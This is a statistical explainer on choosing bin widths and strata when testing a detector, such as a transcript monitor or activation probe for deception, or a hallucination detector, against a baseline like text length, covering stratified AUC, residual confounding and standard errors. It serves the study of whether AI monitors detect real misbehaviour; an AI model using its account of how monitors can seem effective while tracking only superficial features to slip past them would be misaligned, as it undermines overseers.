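# Choosing bin width and number of strata when testing a detector against a baseline score

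## What does comparing a detector's scores within bins of a baseline show?

A detector is any system that scores how likely each case is to have some property, such as deception, factual error or harmful content. It may be a monitor that reads transcripts, a probe on a language model's internal activations, or an ordinary classifier. Cases that have the property are positives, and the rest are negatives. A detector can separate the two groups for a trivial reason. If deceptive transcripts tend to be longer than honest ones, any score that rises with length will rank the deceptive ones higher on average, and so would a word count. A baseline score is an easily computed quantity to test the detector against, often text length and sometimes the risk that a simple model predicts from several features. A common test is to sort the cases into bins of similar baseline score and check whether the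 detector still separates positives from negatives inside each bin.

### Length as a rival to hallucination detectors

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as fact, and researchers have built many detectors for this. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) compared several of these detectors with simple statistics of answer length. They had two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) answer questions from three question-answering datasets, and used GPT-4o mini to judge each answer, counting refusals as hallucinations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting as one half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives AUCs averaged over the three datasets and each detector's correlation with length.

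| Score | AUC, Llama | AUC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (disagreement in meaning among sampled answers) | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Eigenscore (consistency of internal states across samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer is under the model) | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
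| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | | |
| Mean length of sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | | |
| Standard deviation of those lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | | |

On Mistral, mean length does better than every detector in the table except semantic entropy. On Llama, the spread of lengths does slightly better than Eigenscore but worse than three other detectors.

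Janiak and colleagues suggest, based on the correlations, that some of these methods may mostly be measuring length. That is plausible for Eigenscore, but a correlation can't establish it. Any two scores that both run higher for hallucinations will correlate across the pooled answers, even if they have nothing else in common. If half the answers are hallucinations and each score averages one standard deviation higher for them, this alone produces a correlation of 0.2, far below Eigenscore's 0.89. Still, length leaves a fifth of the variance in Eigenscore unexplained, and that fifth could be noise or real information about whether the answers are true.

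*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model's hallucination rate on one dataset rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. But the study found no recurring dependence of the uncertainty scores on length, and concluded that length alone does not explain the performance of every score. A strong link between length and the label therefore does not prove that a given detector depends on length, so each detector has to be tested.

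### Overall, within-bin and stratified AUC

The test needs three versions of the AUC, and six cases are enough to show how they differ. A bin, or stratum, is a group of cases whose baseline scores fall in one interval. Suppose there are two bins, one of short texts and one of long texts.

| Bin | Label | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Positive | 0.3 |
| Short | Negative | 0.2 |
| Short | Negative | 0.4 |
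| Long | Positive | 0.9 |
| Long | Positive | 0.6 |
| Long | Negative | 0.7 |

The overall AUC is computed over all pairs of a positive and a negative, regardless of bin. Three positives and three negatives make nine pairs. The positive at 0.3 outscores one negative, the positive at 0.6 outscores two, and the positive at 0.9 outscores all three. The positive therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67.

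The within-bin AUC uses only pairs from the same bin. In the short bin, the positive scores above one negative and below the other, so the AUC is 0.5. In the long bin, one positive scores above the negative and the other scores below it, so the AUC is again 0.5. All of the detector's apparent skill comes from the five pairs that cross bins. It orders four of them correctly because long texts score higher and most of the positives are long.

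The stratified AUC is the average of the within-bin AUCs, each weighted by its bin's share of the positives. Here the weights are one third and two thirds, and the result is 0.5. The weighting follows from a calculation that *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) sets out for medical tests. For each positive, it takes the share of negatives in the same bin that the positive outscores, counting ties as one half, and then averages these shares over all positives. One-class bins are those with no positives, which contribute nothing, and those with positives but no negatives, which have no AUC to contribute.

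Real data can look much like the six cases. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, collected 15,408 outputs from six vision-language models interpreting chest radiographs. Response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUC of 0.782 over all outputs, and up to 0.908 for a single model. They then split the outputs by question type, which is the baseline here, with length as the detector. Length had an AUC of 0.789 when the prompt asked for a differential diagnosis, 0.645 when it asked for an open description of the image, and 0.449 when it asked a yes-or-no question about a named finding. Yes-or-no questions draw short answers and produce fewer hallucinations, which raises the pooled AUC but doesn't help judge a particular yes-or-no answer.

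### The covariate-adjusted ROC curve

Bins are a device for approximating something more exact, a comparison between positives and negatives with the same baseline score. The biostatisticians Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe gave that target a formal definition. An ordinary receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of positives above the threshold against the share of negatives above it, and the AUC is the area under this curve. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, let the threshold vary with the baseline instead. At each baseline value z, one picks the threshold that a fixed share t of the negatives at that value exceed. The height of the adjusted curve at t is the share of all positives that exceed their own threshold:

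AROC(t) = ∫ ROC_z(t) dP(z | positive)

Here ROC_z is the curve among cases whose baseline score equals z. The integral averages these curves over the distribution of baseline scores among the positives, which is why the stratified AUC weights each bin by its number of positives. The area under the adjusted curve is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative with the same baseline score.

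Their motivating case was prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have higher PSA, so some of the separation in the ordinary ROC curve is due to age. Pooling can also make the overall AUC too low, because it adds noise when a baseline shifts the scores of positives and negatives alike but is unrelated to the label. This can happen when one hospital's equipment reads high. A within-bin AUC above the overall AUC is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

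With these weights, the stratified AUC mostly describes performance on long texts when most positives are long, so failing only on short texts will lower a detector's score only slightly. The weights make no difference if the detector separates positives from negatives equally well at every length. Any increasing transformation of the baseline leaves the target unchanged, so in principle it does not matter whether length is measured in characters or log characters.

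An example from Janes and Pepe shows how much adjustment can lower an AUC. A marker and a covariate are both normally distributed, each averages 1.5 standard deviations higher in positives than in negatives, and the two correlate at 0.9 within each class. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means d apart, the AUC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, so each variable alone has an AUC of 0.86. When the covariate is held fixed, the difference between the classes' mean marker values shrinks to 1.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.15, and the marker's standard deviation shrinks to √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44. The ratio of the two is 0.34, so the adjusted AUC is Φ(0.34/√2) = 0.60.

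In a companion example, the marker is weak. Its mean is only 0.5 standard deviations higher in positives than in negatives, and its correlation with the same strong covariate is just 0.1. Its overall AUC is 0.64, and the same arithmetic again gives an adjusted AUC of 0.60. The two markers therefore carry nearly the same amount of information beyond the covariate, although their overall AUCs make one look excellent and the other poor.

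### Adjusted performance and incremental value

The adjusted AUC differs from incremental value, which is the gain in AUC from adding the detector to the baseline. To measure incremental value, one fits a model that predicts the label from the baseline alone and another that uses both the baseline and the detector, then compares their AUCs over all cases. Kerr and Pepe (2011) showed that adjustment and joint modelling are distinct concepts that coincide only under specific conditions. Janes and Pepe add that it is easy to find examples in which one measure is high and the other low.

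Suppose a detector has an adjusted AUC of 0.76 at every length. If length has no relation to the label, adding the detector to length raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76. If length alone has an AUC of 0.92, adding the same detector raises it only to 0.94 (under the normal model above). The adjusted AUC is the same in both cases, but the gain is smaller in the second because the baseline left little room for improvement.

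With an unusual detector, the stratified AUC can instead miss information that a model using both score and length would find. Suppose high scores indicate deception in short texts and honesty in long ones, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.24, and half the positives fall in each group. The stratified AUC is 0.50, so the detector looks useless. But a model given both score and length can flip the sign for long texts and reach 0.76. The separate within-bin AUCs are therefore worth checking as well as their average.

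Which quantity to report depends on the purpose. Janes and Pepe advise that a covariate which is a good marker in its own right may be better combined with the new marker than adjusted for, and length is often such a covariate. Incremental value is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to run a detector alongside a length check. For example, Wang and Li report that adding stated confidence, question type and image complexity to a model based on length raised its AUC from 0.843 to 0.858. The adjusted AUC is a more direct measure of whether a detector responds to deception or only to length. This matters in practice because the link between length and deception may well disappear when the detector is used on a different model or task.

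### One baseline score for many features

Length is rarely the only trivial explanation. Deceptive transcripts might also contain more code, more refusals or more turns of conversation, and binning on every feature at once soon leaves almost no transcripts in each bin. A result from the study of medical treatments makes it possible to combine these features into a single number and bin on that instead.

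Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, considered patients whose chance of receiving a treatment was related to their characteristics x. They defined a balancing score as any function b(x) such that treated and untreated patients with the same b(x) have the same distribution of x. They proved that the probability of treatment given x, which they named the propensity score, is the coarsest balancing score, and that any finer score is also a balancing score.

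The same argument holds with the true label in place of treatment. Among transcripts whose probability of being positive, given their features, is exactly 0.2, a fifth of the long ones full of code are positive by definition, and so are a fifth of the short ones without code. Once the probability is known, the features give no further information about the label. Positives and negatives in this group therefore have the same distribution of length, amount of code and other features, although any particular pair may differ. A detector that depends only on those features will have an AUC of exactly 0.5 within the group. Finer scores balance the features too, so one can also bin on predicted risk and length together.

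Epidemiologists already make comparisons within bins of a score. In *Control for Confounding in Case-Control Studies Using the Stratification Score*, Allen and Satten (2011) modelled the probability of disease from potential confounders and showed that this probability is a "retrospective balancing score", similar in role to the propensity score.

However, only the balancing result applies here. Rosenbaum and Rubin also showed that comparing treated and untreated patients at equal propensity gives the average effect of the treatment, but this required assuming strong ignorability. That means that, given x, treatment is independent of how the patient would respond with it and without it, and every patient has some chance of either. A label is not an intervention, because nobody assigned deception to a transcript and there is no second version of the same transcript with the label switched.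 *Selecting External Controls for Internal Cases Using Stratification Score Matching Methods* (2022) likewise uses the score for balance but rejects strong ignorability as inappropriate for its case-control data. So a within-bin AUC above 0.5 shows that the detector's scores differ between positives and negatives with similar baseline scores, but not that deception caused the difference, which might come from a feature missing from the baseline.

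The theorem is also about the true probability, but in practice we have only an estimate. A simple model that gets the effect of length wrong will leave some imbalance in length. Fitting the model on separate cases is safer, because if it has memorised the labels, its predictions will separate positives from negatives for that reason alone.

### A detector that measures only length

An invented dataset is useful for judging a choice of bins because the right answer is known in advance. This one has 2,000 transcripts, 100 of them positive. Log length is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, and its mean is one standard deviation higher for positives. If a standard deviation corresponds to a doubling, the typical positive is twice as long as the typical negative. Length alone has an AUC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76.

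The detector correlates at 0.8 with log length within each class and carries no other information about the label. With length in standard deviations from the negatives' mean, one can write its score as

score = 0.8 × length + 0.6 × noise

where the noise is standard normal and has the same distribution in positives and negatives. The scores have standard deviation 1 in each class and average 0.8 higher for positives, so the overall AUC is Φ(0.8/√2) = 0.71. Someone who saw only that number might reasonably think the detector useful. Between a positive and a negative of exactly equal length, the length terms cancel and only the noise remains, so the AUC is 0.50.

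Within wide bins, positives are still longer than negatives on average, a problem known as residual confounding, so the stratified AUC stays above 0.50 even for this detector. Narrow bins remove most of that difference, but each one contains so few of the 100 positives that its AUC is mostly noise, and the AUC can't be computed in some bins.

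## How much baseline signal is left inside a bin?

The statistician William Cochran gave the standard answer in 1968, in *The effectiveness of adjustment by subclassification in removing bias in observational studies*. He considered two groups that differ on a covariate such as age, and asked how much of the resulting bias in a comparison of their means is removed by comparing them within bins of that covariate. If the covariate is normally distributed and each bin holds the same share of cases, the answer depends on the number of bins.

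| Number of bins | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bias removed | 64% | 79% | 86% | 90% | 92% |

Rosenbaum and Rubin cited Cochran for the rule that five bins remove at least 90% of the bias "for many continuous distributions", and used five in their worked example. Five then became the usual choice. The 90% figure is correct for the problem Cochran studied, but a stratified AUC differs from that problem in ways that leave more of the baseline signal in place.

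### Where the 90% comes from

Suppose a covariate x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes, with mean 0 among negatives and a higher mean, m, among positives. A value x is then exp(mx − m²/2) times as common among positives as among negatives. When m is small, this factor is about 1 + mx. Positives within a bin therefore fall slightly more often toward its high end, which raises their mean above the negatives' mean by about m times the variance of x in the bin.

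Before binning, the baseline score has variance 1 and the two groups' means differ by m. Within bins, the average difference is m times the average within-bin variance. The total variance is the average within-bin variance plus the variance between bin means, so the share of the difference that binning removes equals the share of the variance that lies between bins.

For five bins, the edges are at −0.84, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.84 standard deviations, and the means of the bins are −1.400, −0.532, 0, 0.532 and 1.400. Each bin holds a fifth of the cases, so the variance between bins is

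0.2 × (1.400² + 0.532² + 0² + 0.532² + 1.400²) = 0.897

and the remaining 0.103 lies within them. The two end bins account for 85% of that remainder, because they have no outer edge and take in the whole of each tail. A covariate spread evenly over a finite range has no tails, and five equal bins would then remove 1 − 1/5² = 96% of the bias.

The calculation assumes that the covariate is normal with the same standard deviation in both groups, that the shift between the groups is small, and that the quantity whose means are compared changes linearly with the covariate. It also assumes that each bin is weighted by its share of all cases, which here is one fifth. A detector test violates this last assumption by design, because the stratified AUC weights each bin by its positives. The AUC is also not a difference between means.

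### From means to AUCs

In a narrow bin, simple formulas give the AUC of the baseline and of a detector that depends only on the baseline. Let the bin be w standard deviations wide, and let u be a case's signed distance from the bin's centre. The negatives are spread almost evenly across the bin, so the variance of u among them is about w²/12. By the argument above, the mean of u is about m × w²/12 higher among the positives than among the negatives.

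Now rank the cases by the baseline itself. A positive at u outranks a share ½ + u/w of the negatives. Averaging over the positives replaces u with its mean, mw²/12, so

AUC of the baseline ≈ 0.5 + mw/12

Next take a detector whose score is r times the baseline plus normal noise of standard deviation s, where the noise has no relation to the label. For a positive and a negative whose baselines differ by d, the scores differ by rd plus two noise terms, which together have standard deviation s√2. The positive scores higher with probability Φ(rd/(s√2)). Near zero the function Φ has slope 1/√(2π), so this probability exceeds one half by about rd/(2s√π). The average of d is again mw²/12, which gives

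excess of the detector's AUC over 0.5 ≈ r·m·w²/(24·s·√π)

Halving the width of a bin therefore halves the baseline's excess but cuts the detector's excess to a quarter. The baseline's AUC depends only on order, and any difference in length puts two texts in order, so narrowing the bin reduces its excess only by making the longer text less likely to be the positive. With a noisy detector, narrowing the bin also brings the texts' lengths closer together, so the noise reverses their order more often.

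In the running example of 2,000 transcripts, m is 1, r is 0.8 and s is 0.6. Inside a bin 0.59 standard deviations wide, length has an AUC of about 0.549 and the length-only detector has an AUC of about 0.511. Only the product mw has to be small inside a narrow bin, even though the shift of one standard deviation is not small.

The second formula is also accurate only when rw is small compared with s, because Φ flattens for larger differences. Suppose a detector correlates at 0.99 with length within each class, so that s is 0.14. In the same bin, the formula gives it an excess of 0.057, which can't be right because length itself has an excess of only 0.049. Since the detector is nearly a copy of length, its excess shrinks with bin width much as length's does, until the bins become very narrow.

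With two normal distributions of equal spread, the log odds of being positive rise by m for each standard deviation of the baseline, so mw is the change in log odds across the bin. You can therefore use the first formula when the baseline is a predicted risk. If the odds double across a bin, mw is ln 2, or 0.69, and ranking by risk gives an AUC of about 0.5 + 0.69/12 = 0.56 inside it.

Absolute differences in risk can understate the signal left in a bin. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that if a coarse score is always within ε of the true probability, then within its bins the joint probability of label and features differs by at most 2ε from what it would be if the two were independent. This guarantee is weak when positives are rare. For example, risks from 0.01 to 0.05 all lie within 0.02 of 0.03, so the imbalance is at most 0.04, but the odds rise more than fivefold across that bin. If the negatives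 are spread evenly over the log odds, ranking by risk within the bin gives an AUC of 0.63.

### Five bins in the running example

Suppose we cut the 2,000 transcripts into five bins at the quintiles of the negatives' log lengths, so each bin holds 380 of the 1,900 negatives. The table gives expected values under the model, with lengths in standard deviations from the negatives' mean.

| Log length | Expected positives | Positives' mean minus negatives' mean | AUC of length | AUC of the length-only detector |
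|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.84 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 0.606 | 0.553 |
| −0.84 to −0.25 | 7.2 | 0.03 | 0.548 | 0.510 |
| −0.25 to 0.25 | 12.3 | 0.02 | 0.542 | 0.508 |
| 0.25 to 0.84 | 20.9 | 0.03 | 0.549 | 0.510 |
| Above 0.84 | 56.3 | 0.30 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Average weighted by positives | | 0.18 | 0.604 | 0.555 |

The three middle bins work well, and the narrow-bin formulas predict their AUCs to within about 0.001. Almost all the trouble is in the top bin, which holds 56 of the 100 positives.

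The figures for that bin come from the standard formula for the mean of a normal distribution above a cut-off. The negatives average 0.280/0.200 = 1.40 and the positives average 1 + 0.394/0.563 = 1.70, so the positives are still 0.30 standard deviations longer. If each standard deviation is again a doubling, the typical positive in the top bin is about 23% longer than the typical negative there.

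This difference in length adds 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 to the positives' mean detector score. Within the bin, the variance of log length is 0.22 for negatives and 0.40 for positives, so the detector's scores have variances of 0.64 × 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.50 and 0.64 × 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.62. Treating the scores as normal gives an AUC of Φ(0.24/√(0.50 + 0.62)) = 0.59, and exact integration gives 0.588.

Weighted by positives, the bins' excesses over 0.5 add up to

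0.033 × 0.053 + 0.072 × 0.010 + 0.123 × 0.008 + 0.209 × 0.010 + 0.563 × 0.088 = 0.055

The stratified AUC is therefore 0.555 instead of 0.50, and the top bin contributes about nine tenths of the excess. Binning lowered the detector's AUC from 0.71 to 0.555, which removes 74% of the original excess over 0.50, well short of 90%.

### Why 90% is too hopeful here

Most of the shortfall comes from weighting the bins by positives. Before binning, the average difference in log length between positives and negatives was 1. If the five bins counted equally, the average difference within bins would be 0.11, so binning would have removed 89% of the original difference, almost exactly Cochran's figure despite the large shift. Weighting by positives leaves a difference of 0.18, so binning removed only 82%. Equal weights would also lower the length-only detector's average AUC from 0.555 to 0.534.

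The weights do this much harm because so many positives fall in the top bin, which has no upper edge. About 16 of its 56 positives (28%) are more than two standard deviations above the negatives' mean, compared with 43 of its 380 negatives (11%). Length ranks positives above negatives in this bin as well as it would in a closed bin about 1.8 standard deviations wide, three times the width of the neighbouring bin.

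Crowding of this kind is common whenever the baseline predicts the label well. Rosenbaum and Rubin divided 1,515 heart patients into five equal bins by their estimated probability of having surgery rather than drug treatment. Each bin had 303 patients, and the number who had surgery was 234, 164, 98, 68 and 26, from the highest bin to the lowest. The top bin held 40% of the surgical patients but only 7% of the others. They weighted bins by total number of patients, so the top bin got a fifth of the weight. Weighting by number of surgical patients would have doubled that.

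Their five bins nevertheless balanced the 74 covariates very well. For the covariate that differed most between the groups, the F-statistic, which measures the difference between the groups' means relative to chance variation, fell from 51.8 before binning to 0.4 after. This is good evidence that five bins of a combined score can balance the separate features that went into it. But a covariate only loosely related to the score will look balanced even if the score still differs between the groups inside the end bins. A detector that closely follows the score can pick up that remaining difference.

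The rest of the gap comes from measuring AUCs instead of means. AUC depends on the difference between the groups relative to the spread of the detector's scores. Binning by length reduces both, so it removes less of the excess AUC than of the difference in means. Under Cochran's conditions, a small shift and equal weights, five bins would remove 90% of the difference in means but about 86% of this detector's excess AUC. This shortfall is larger for a detector with less noise. In the running example, length itself goes from an AUC of 0.76 to a stratified AUC of 0.604, so 40% of its excess over 0.5 remains.

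The same problem occurs in medical studies. *Confounding adjustment performance of ordinal analysis methods in stroke studies* reports simulations that estimated the probability that a random patient in one group has a better outcome than a random patient in the other, which is an AUC. With five continuous confounders, sorting patients into 1,024 possible strata left a bias of 0.04 in that probability. Strata based on a single propensity score left 0.02, and regression left 0.00. A bias of 0.04 would matter when deciding whether a detector with a stratified AUC of 0.55 is any good.

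Collecting more data does not help if the bins stay the same. *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification* (2016) describes binning as a histogram approximation to an average over the exact score, and notes that with a fixed number of bins the estimate does not converge to the true value as the sample grows. With 100 positives, an excess of 0.055 could be mistaken for sampling error. With 10,000 positives and the same five bins, the stratified AUC would still be about 0.555, but its confidence interval would exclude 0.50, and the length-only detector would appear to pass the test. *Determination of the Optimal Number of Strata for Bias Reduction* (Akers, 2010) used simulations with up to 50,000 cases and found that using more than five bins removed more bias, especially in large samples.

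### The most that residual confounding can explain

The excess left in a bin depends on the detector's noise and on how the detector depends on the baseline, which are usually unknown. We can still set an upper limit without knowing either, because inside any bin, a detector with no information beyond the baseline cannot have a higher AUC than the best ranking that uses the baseline alone.

To prove this, take two texts from the same bin, one positive and one negative, with lengths a and b. Write f₁ for the density of lengths among positives and f₀ for the density among negatives. Given the two lengths, the probability that the text of length a is the positive is

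p = f₁(a)f₀(b) / [f₁(a)f₀(b) + f₁(b)f₀(a)]

Let q be the probability that the detector gives the text of length a the higher score, counting ties as one half. If the detector has no information beyond length, its score for a text of a given length has the same distribution whether the text is positive or negative, so q does not depend on which text is the positive. The detector then orders the pair correctly with probability

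qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. Always placing first the text whose length has the higher ratio f₁/f₀ achieves that maximum. The odds of being positive at a given length are this ratio times the overall odds, so this rule ranks texts by their risk given length. The AUC in the bin is the average probability of correct order over all pairs of a positive and a negative, so a ranking that is best for every pair also gives the highest AUC.

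In the running example, noise makes the length-only detector less accurate than ranking by length. If one text in a pair is a standard deviation longer than the other, the longer one is the positive with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.73, so ranking by length is correct 73% of the time. The length-only detector scores the longer text higher with probability Φ(0.8/(0.6√2)) = 0.83, so it is correct with probability 0.83 × 0.73 + 0.17 × 0.27 = 0.65.

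Since the limit holds in every bin, it also holds for the stratified AUC if both averages use the same weights. In the running example with five bins, a detector that depends only on length can't have a stratified AUC above 0.604, even without noise. A true stratified AUC of 0.65 would therefore have to reflect something besides length, while a value of 0.58 could come from residual confounding or from a modest amount of real information.

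Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) compute a limit of this kind in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*. They study verifiers, models that check an AI-written statement about a patient's radiograph against the patient's report and a cited reference text. A verifier might ignore the report and judge only whether the reference supports the statement, so they calculate the highest AUC any verifier could reach with the statement and the reference but not the report. A verifier that exceeds this AUC must be using the report.

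Their results show why a high AUC alone would not have established that a verifier uses the report. On one dataset, a word-frequency model that never received the report had an AUC of 0.966, higher than any of the general language models or public verifiers in the comparison. They also compared pairs of examples with the same statement and reference but different reports, which is like using a bin of zero width. The word-frequency model necessarily scores 0.5 on these pairs because it receives the same input for both examples, while verifiers trained to use the report ordered 90% to 93% of the pairs correctly.

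### When the baseline is not the best ranking

Within a bin, the highest AUC that a score based only on the baseline can reach is the AUC of the risk given the baseline. This equals the baseline's own AUC only if the risk rises steadily with the baseline throughout the bin. If the risk falls steadily, the best ranking is the baseline in reverse. If it rises and then falls, neither order is best, and the baseline's own AUC in the bin is too low to serve as the limit.

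Unequal variances are enough to cause this. As Rosenbaum and Rubin point out, if a covariate varies much more in one group than in the other, most of the cases with very low or very high values come from the more variable group. In their example from the Salk polio vaccine trial, parents who volunteered their children for vaccination had more education than the parents of the control children, and their education varied less.

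Honest transcripts could likewise range from one-line answers to long reports, while deceptive ones cluster around a medium length. Suppose log length has the same mean in both classes but a standard deviation of 1 for honest transcripts and 0.5 for deceptive ones. Length then has an AUC of exactly 0.50. But a detector that gives higher scores to transcripts closer to the mean log length has an AUC of (2/π) × arctan(2) ≈ 0.70, although it uses only length. Comparing it with raw length would wrongly suggest that it adds independent information. Narrower bins reduce the problem, because the risk rises or falls steadily in every bin except the one that contains the peak. In that bin, the limit has to come from an estimate of the risk at each length.

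## What do narrow bins cost in precision and coverage?

Narrower bins leave less of the baseline's signal inside them, but they also spread the same cases over more bins. A bin with three or four positives has an AUC too noisy to use on its own, but it can usually still contribute to the stratified AUC, which loses precision mainly where negatives are scarce. If a bin has no negatives, its positives drop out of the comparison.

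### The standard error of a single bin

Suppose a detector has no information within a bin, so that its scores for the n1 positives and the n0 negatives come from the same distribution. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Mann-Whitney test* gives the variance of the number of pairs in which the positive scores higher as n1·n0·(n1 + n0 + 1)/12. Dividing by (n1·n0)², the square of the total number of pairs, gives

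variance of the AUC = (n1 + n0 + 1)/(12·n1·n0)

When negatives are plentiful, the variance of a useless detector's AUC is about 1/(12·n1), where n1 is the number of positives. Each positive outscores some share of the negatives, and that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The AUC is the average of n1 such shares. Adding more negatives then barely improves precision. With 12 positives, going from 380 negatives to 3,800 lowers the standard error only from 0.085 to 0.083.

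The table applies the formula to the five bins of the running example, with the expected numbers of positives rounded. The last column gives the range in which a useless detector's AUC would fall 95% of the time.

| Bin | Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% range for a useless detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest fifth | 3 | 380 | 0.168 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Second | 7 | 380 | 0.110 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
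| Third | 12 | 380 | 0.085 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Fourth | 21 | 380 | 0.065 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| Longest fifth | 56 | 380 | 0.041 | 0.42 to 0.58 |

An AUC of 0.70 would be strong evidence in the top bin and no evidence in the bottom two. Reading many bins at once also makes a false positive more likely, because in about one in twenty bins where the detector is useless, its AUC will fall outside the 95% range by chance.

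The formula holds exactly only for a detector with no information. The general version is in Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. If A is the true AUC, then

variance = [A(1 − A) + (n1 − 1)(Q1 − A²) + (n0 − 1)(Q2 − A²)]/(n1·n0)

Here Q1 is the probability that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q2 is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. If the detector is useless, each of the three scores has a 1/3 chance of being the lowest and a 1/3 chance of being the highest, so Q1 and Q2 are both 1/3 and the formula reduces to the one above. For other values of A, Hanley and McNeil suggest approximating Q1 as A/(2 − A) and Q2 as 2A²/(1 + A), which assumes exponentially distributed scores. In the top bin of the running example, the standard error is still 0.041 at an AUC of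 0.70 and falls to 0.033 at 0.85. The simpler formula is therefore good enough for planning unless the detector is very strong.

Both formulas assume independent cases, but ten transcripts generated from one prompt may carry much less information than ten from different prompts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, for example, notes that its intervals do not account for dependence between prompts from the same source document.

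*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) points out that the observed AUC in a subgroup already has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate. A more precise estimate for a small bin therefore requires accepting some bias and borrowing information from other bins. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) did this in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, for a model that predicts death after head injury, with hospitals in place of bins. They fitted a regression in which the relation between predicted risk and death could vary by hospital, with estimates for small hospitals pulled toward the average. They then calculated the AUC that the regression implied for each hospital.

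In their simulations of 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, this reduced the average root-mean-square error from 0.047 to 0.028. But it did not help at the hospital with the lowest true AUC, 0.664. There the estimate averaged 0.051 too high, and its error was slightly larger than that of the ordinary AUC. This is a serious drawback if we are looking at single bins to find one where the detector fails.

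### The standard error of the average

Different bins contain different cases, so their errors are independent. The variance of a weighted average is then the sum of the bins' variances, each multiplied by its squared weight, a property that *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) uses for the same pairwise statistic in clinical trials. Write n1k and n0k for the numbers of positives and negatives in bin k, and N1 for the total number of positives in all the bins. The weight of bin k is n1k/N1, so for a detector with no information within bins

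variance of the stratified AUC = Σ (n1k/N1)² × (n1k + n0k + 1)/(12·n1k·n0k)

= [1/(12·N1²)] × Σ n1k·(1 + (n1k + 1)/n0k)

If every bin has many more negatives than positives, the fraction (n1k + 1)/n0k is small and the sum is close to N1. The variance is then about 1/(12·N1), whatever the number of bins. Each positive contributes a share with variance 1/12, however many other positives are in its bin.

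In the running example, we can cut the transcripts into any number of bins with equal numbers of negatives. The table gives the standard error of the stratified AUC for a useless detector, allowing for chance variation in how many positives land in each bin.

| Number of bins | Negatives per bin | Average positives per bin | Standard error of the stratified AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 100 | 0.030 |
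| 5 | 380 | 20 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 95 | 5 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 19 | 1 | 0.032 |

With 100 bins, the AUC from a bin with one positive and 19 negatives has a standard error of 0.30, which is too large for it to be useful by itself. But the average over all the bins is only about 8% less precise than an AUC computed with all the data in one bin. By comparison, using five bins left enough confounding to raise the length-only detector's AUC by 0.055, nearly twice the standard error of the average.

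Statisticians who compare patients in pairs rely on the same behaviour. *Stratified proportional win‐fractions regression analysis* develops a method whose inference allows the number of strata to grow with the sample size. The method can handle matched pairs, the extreme case of small strata, and a continuous variable cut into many groups.

### Bins with few negatives

The fraction (n1k + 1)/n0k is large when a bin has more positives than negatives. This typically happens at high baseline risk, where the positives are concentrated and the weights are largest.

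Suppose 40 of 100 positives fall in a bin with only 5 negatives, and the other 60 are in bins with plenty. The bin with 5 negatives contributes 40 × (1 + 41/5) = 368 to the sum, instead of the roughly 40 it would contribute with plentiful negatives. The total is about 428, so the standard error of the stratified AUC is √(428/120,000) = 0.060, about double the 0.029 it would be if negatives were plentiful in every bin. The increase is this large because all 40 positives in that bin are compared with the same five negatives. If those five happen to have unusually high scores, the detector seems to do worse on all 40 positives at once.

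Rosenbaum and Rubin, for example, divided heart patients into five bins. With surgery as the label, the top bin has 234 positives but only 69 negatives, and it would account for 62% of the variance of a stratified AUC.

One remedy is to give such bins less weight. Weights proportional to n1k·n0k/(n1k + n0k + 1) minimise the variance for a useless detector. In the example with 40 positives and 5 negatives, they would reduce the standard error from 0.060 to 0.036. But the crowded bin's weight would fall from 40% to about 7%, so the result would depend little on the cases with the highest baseline risk. The result's expected value would also change unless the detector works equally well in every bin.

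That change can be large. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) calculated a mortality model's AUC within each of 35 European hospitals, using a version of the AUC suited to survival times, and combined the results with several sets of weights. Equal weights gave 0.75, while weights based on each hospital's estimated variance gave 0.84. Part of the gap came from a small hospital that got a large weight because its estimated standard error was small for its size. Standard errors shrink as an AUC approaches 1, so variance weights estimated from the data can favour bins where the detector did well by luck. Weights calculated only from the counts avoid this problem.

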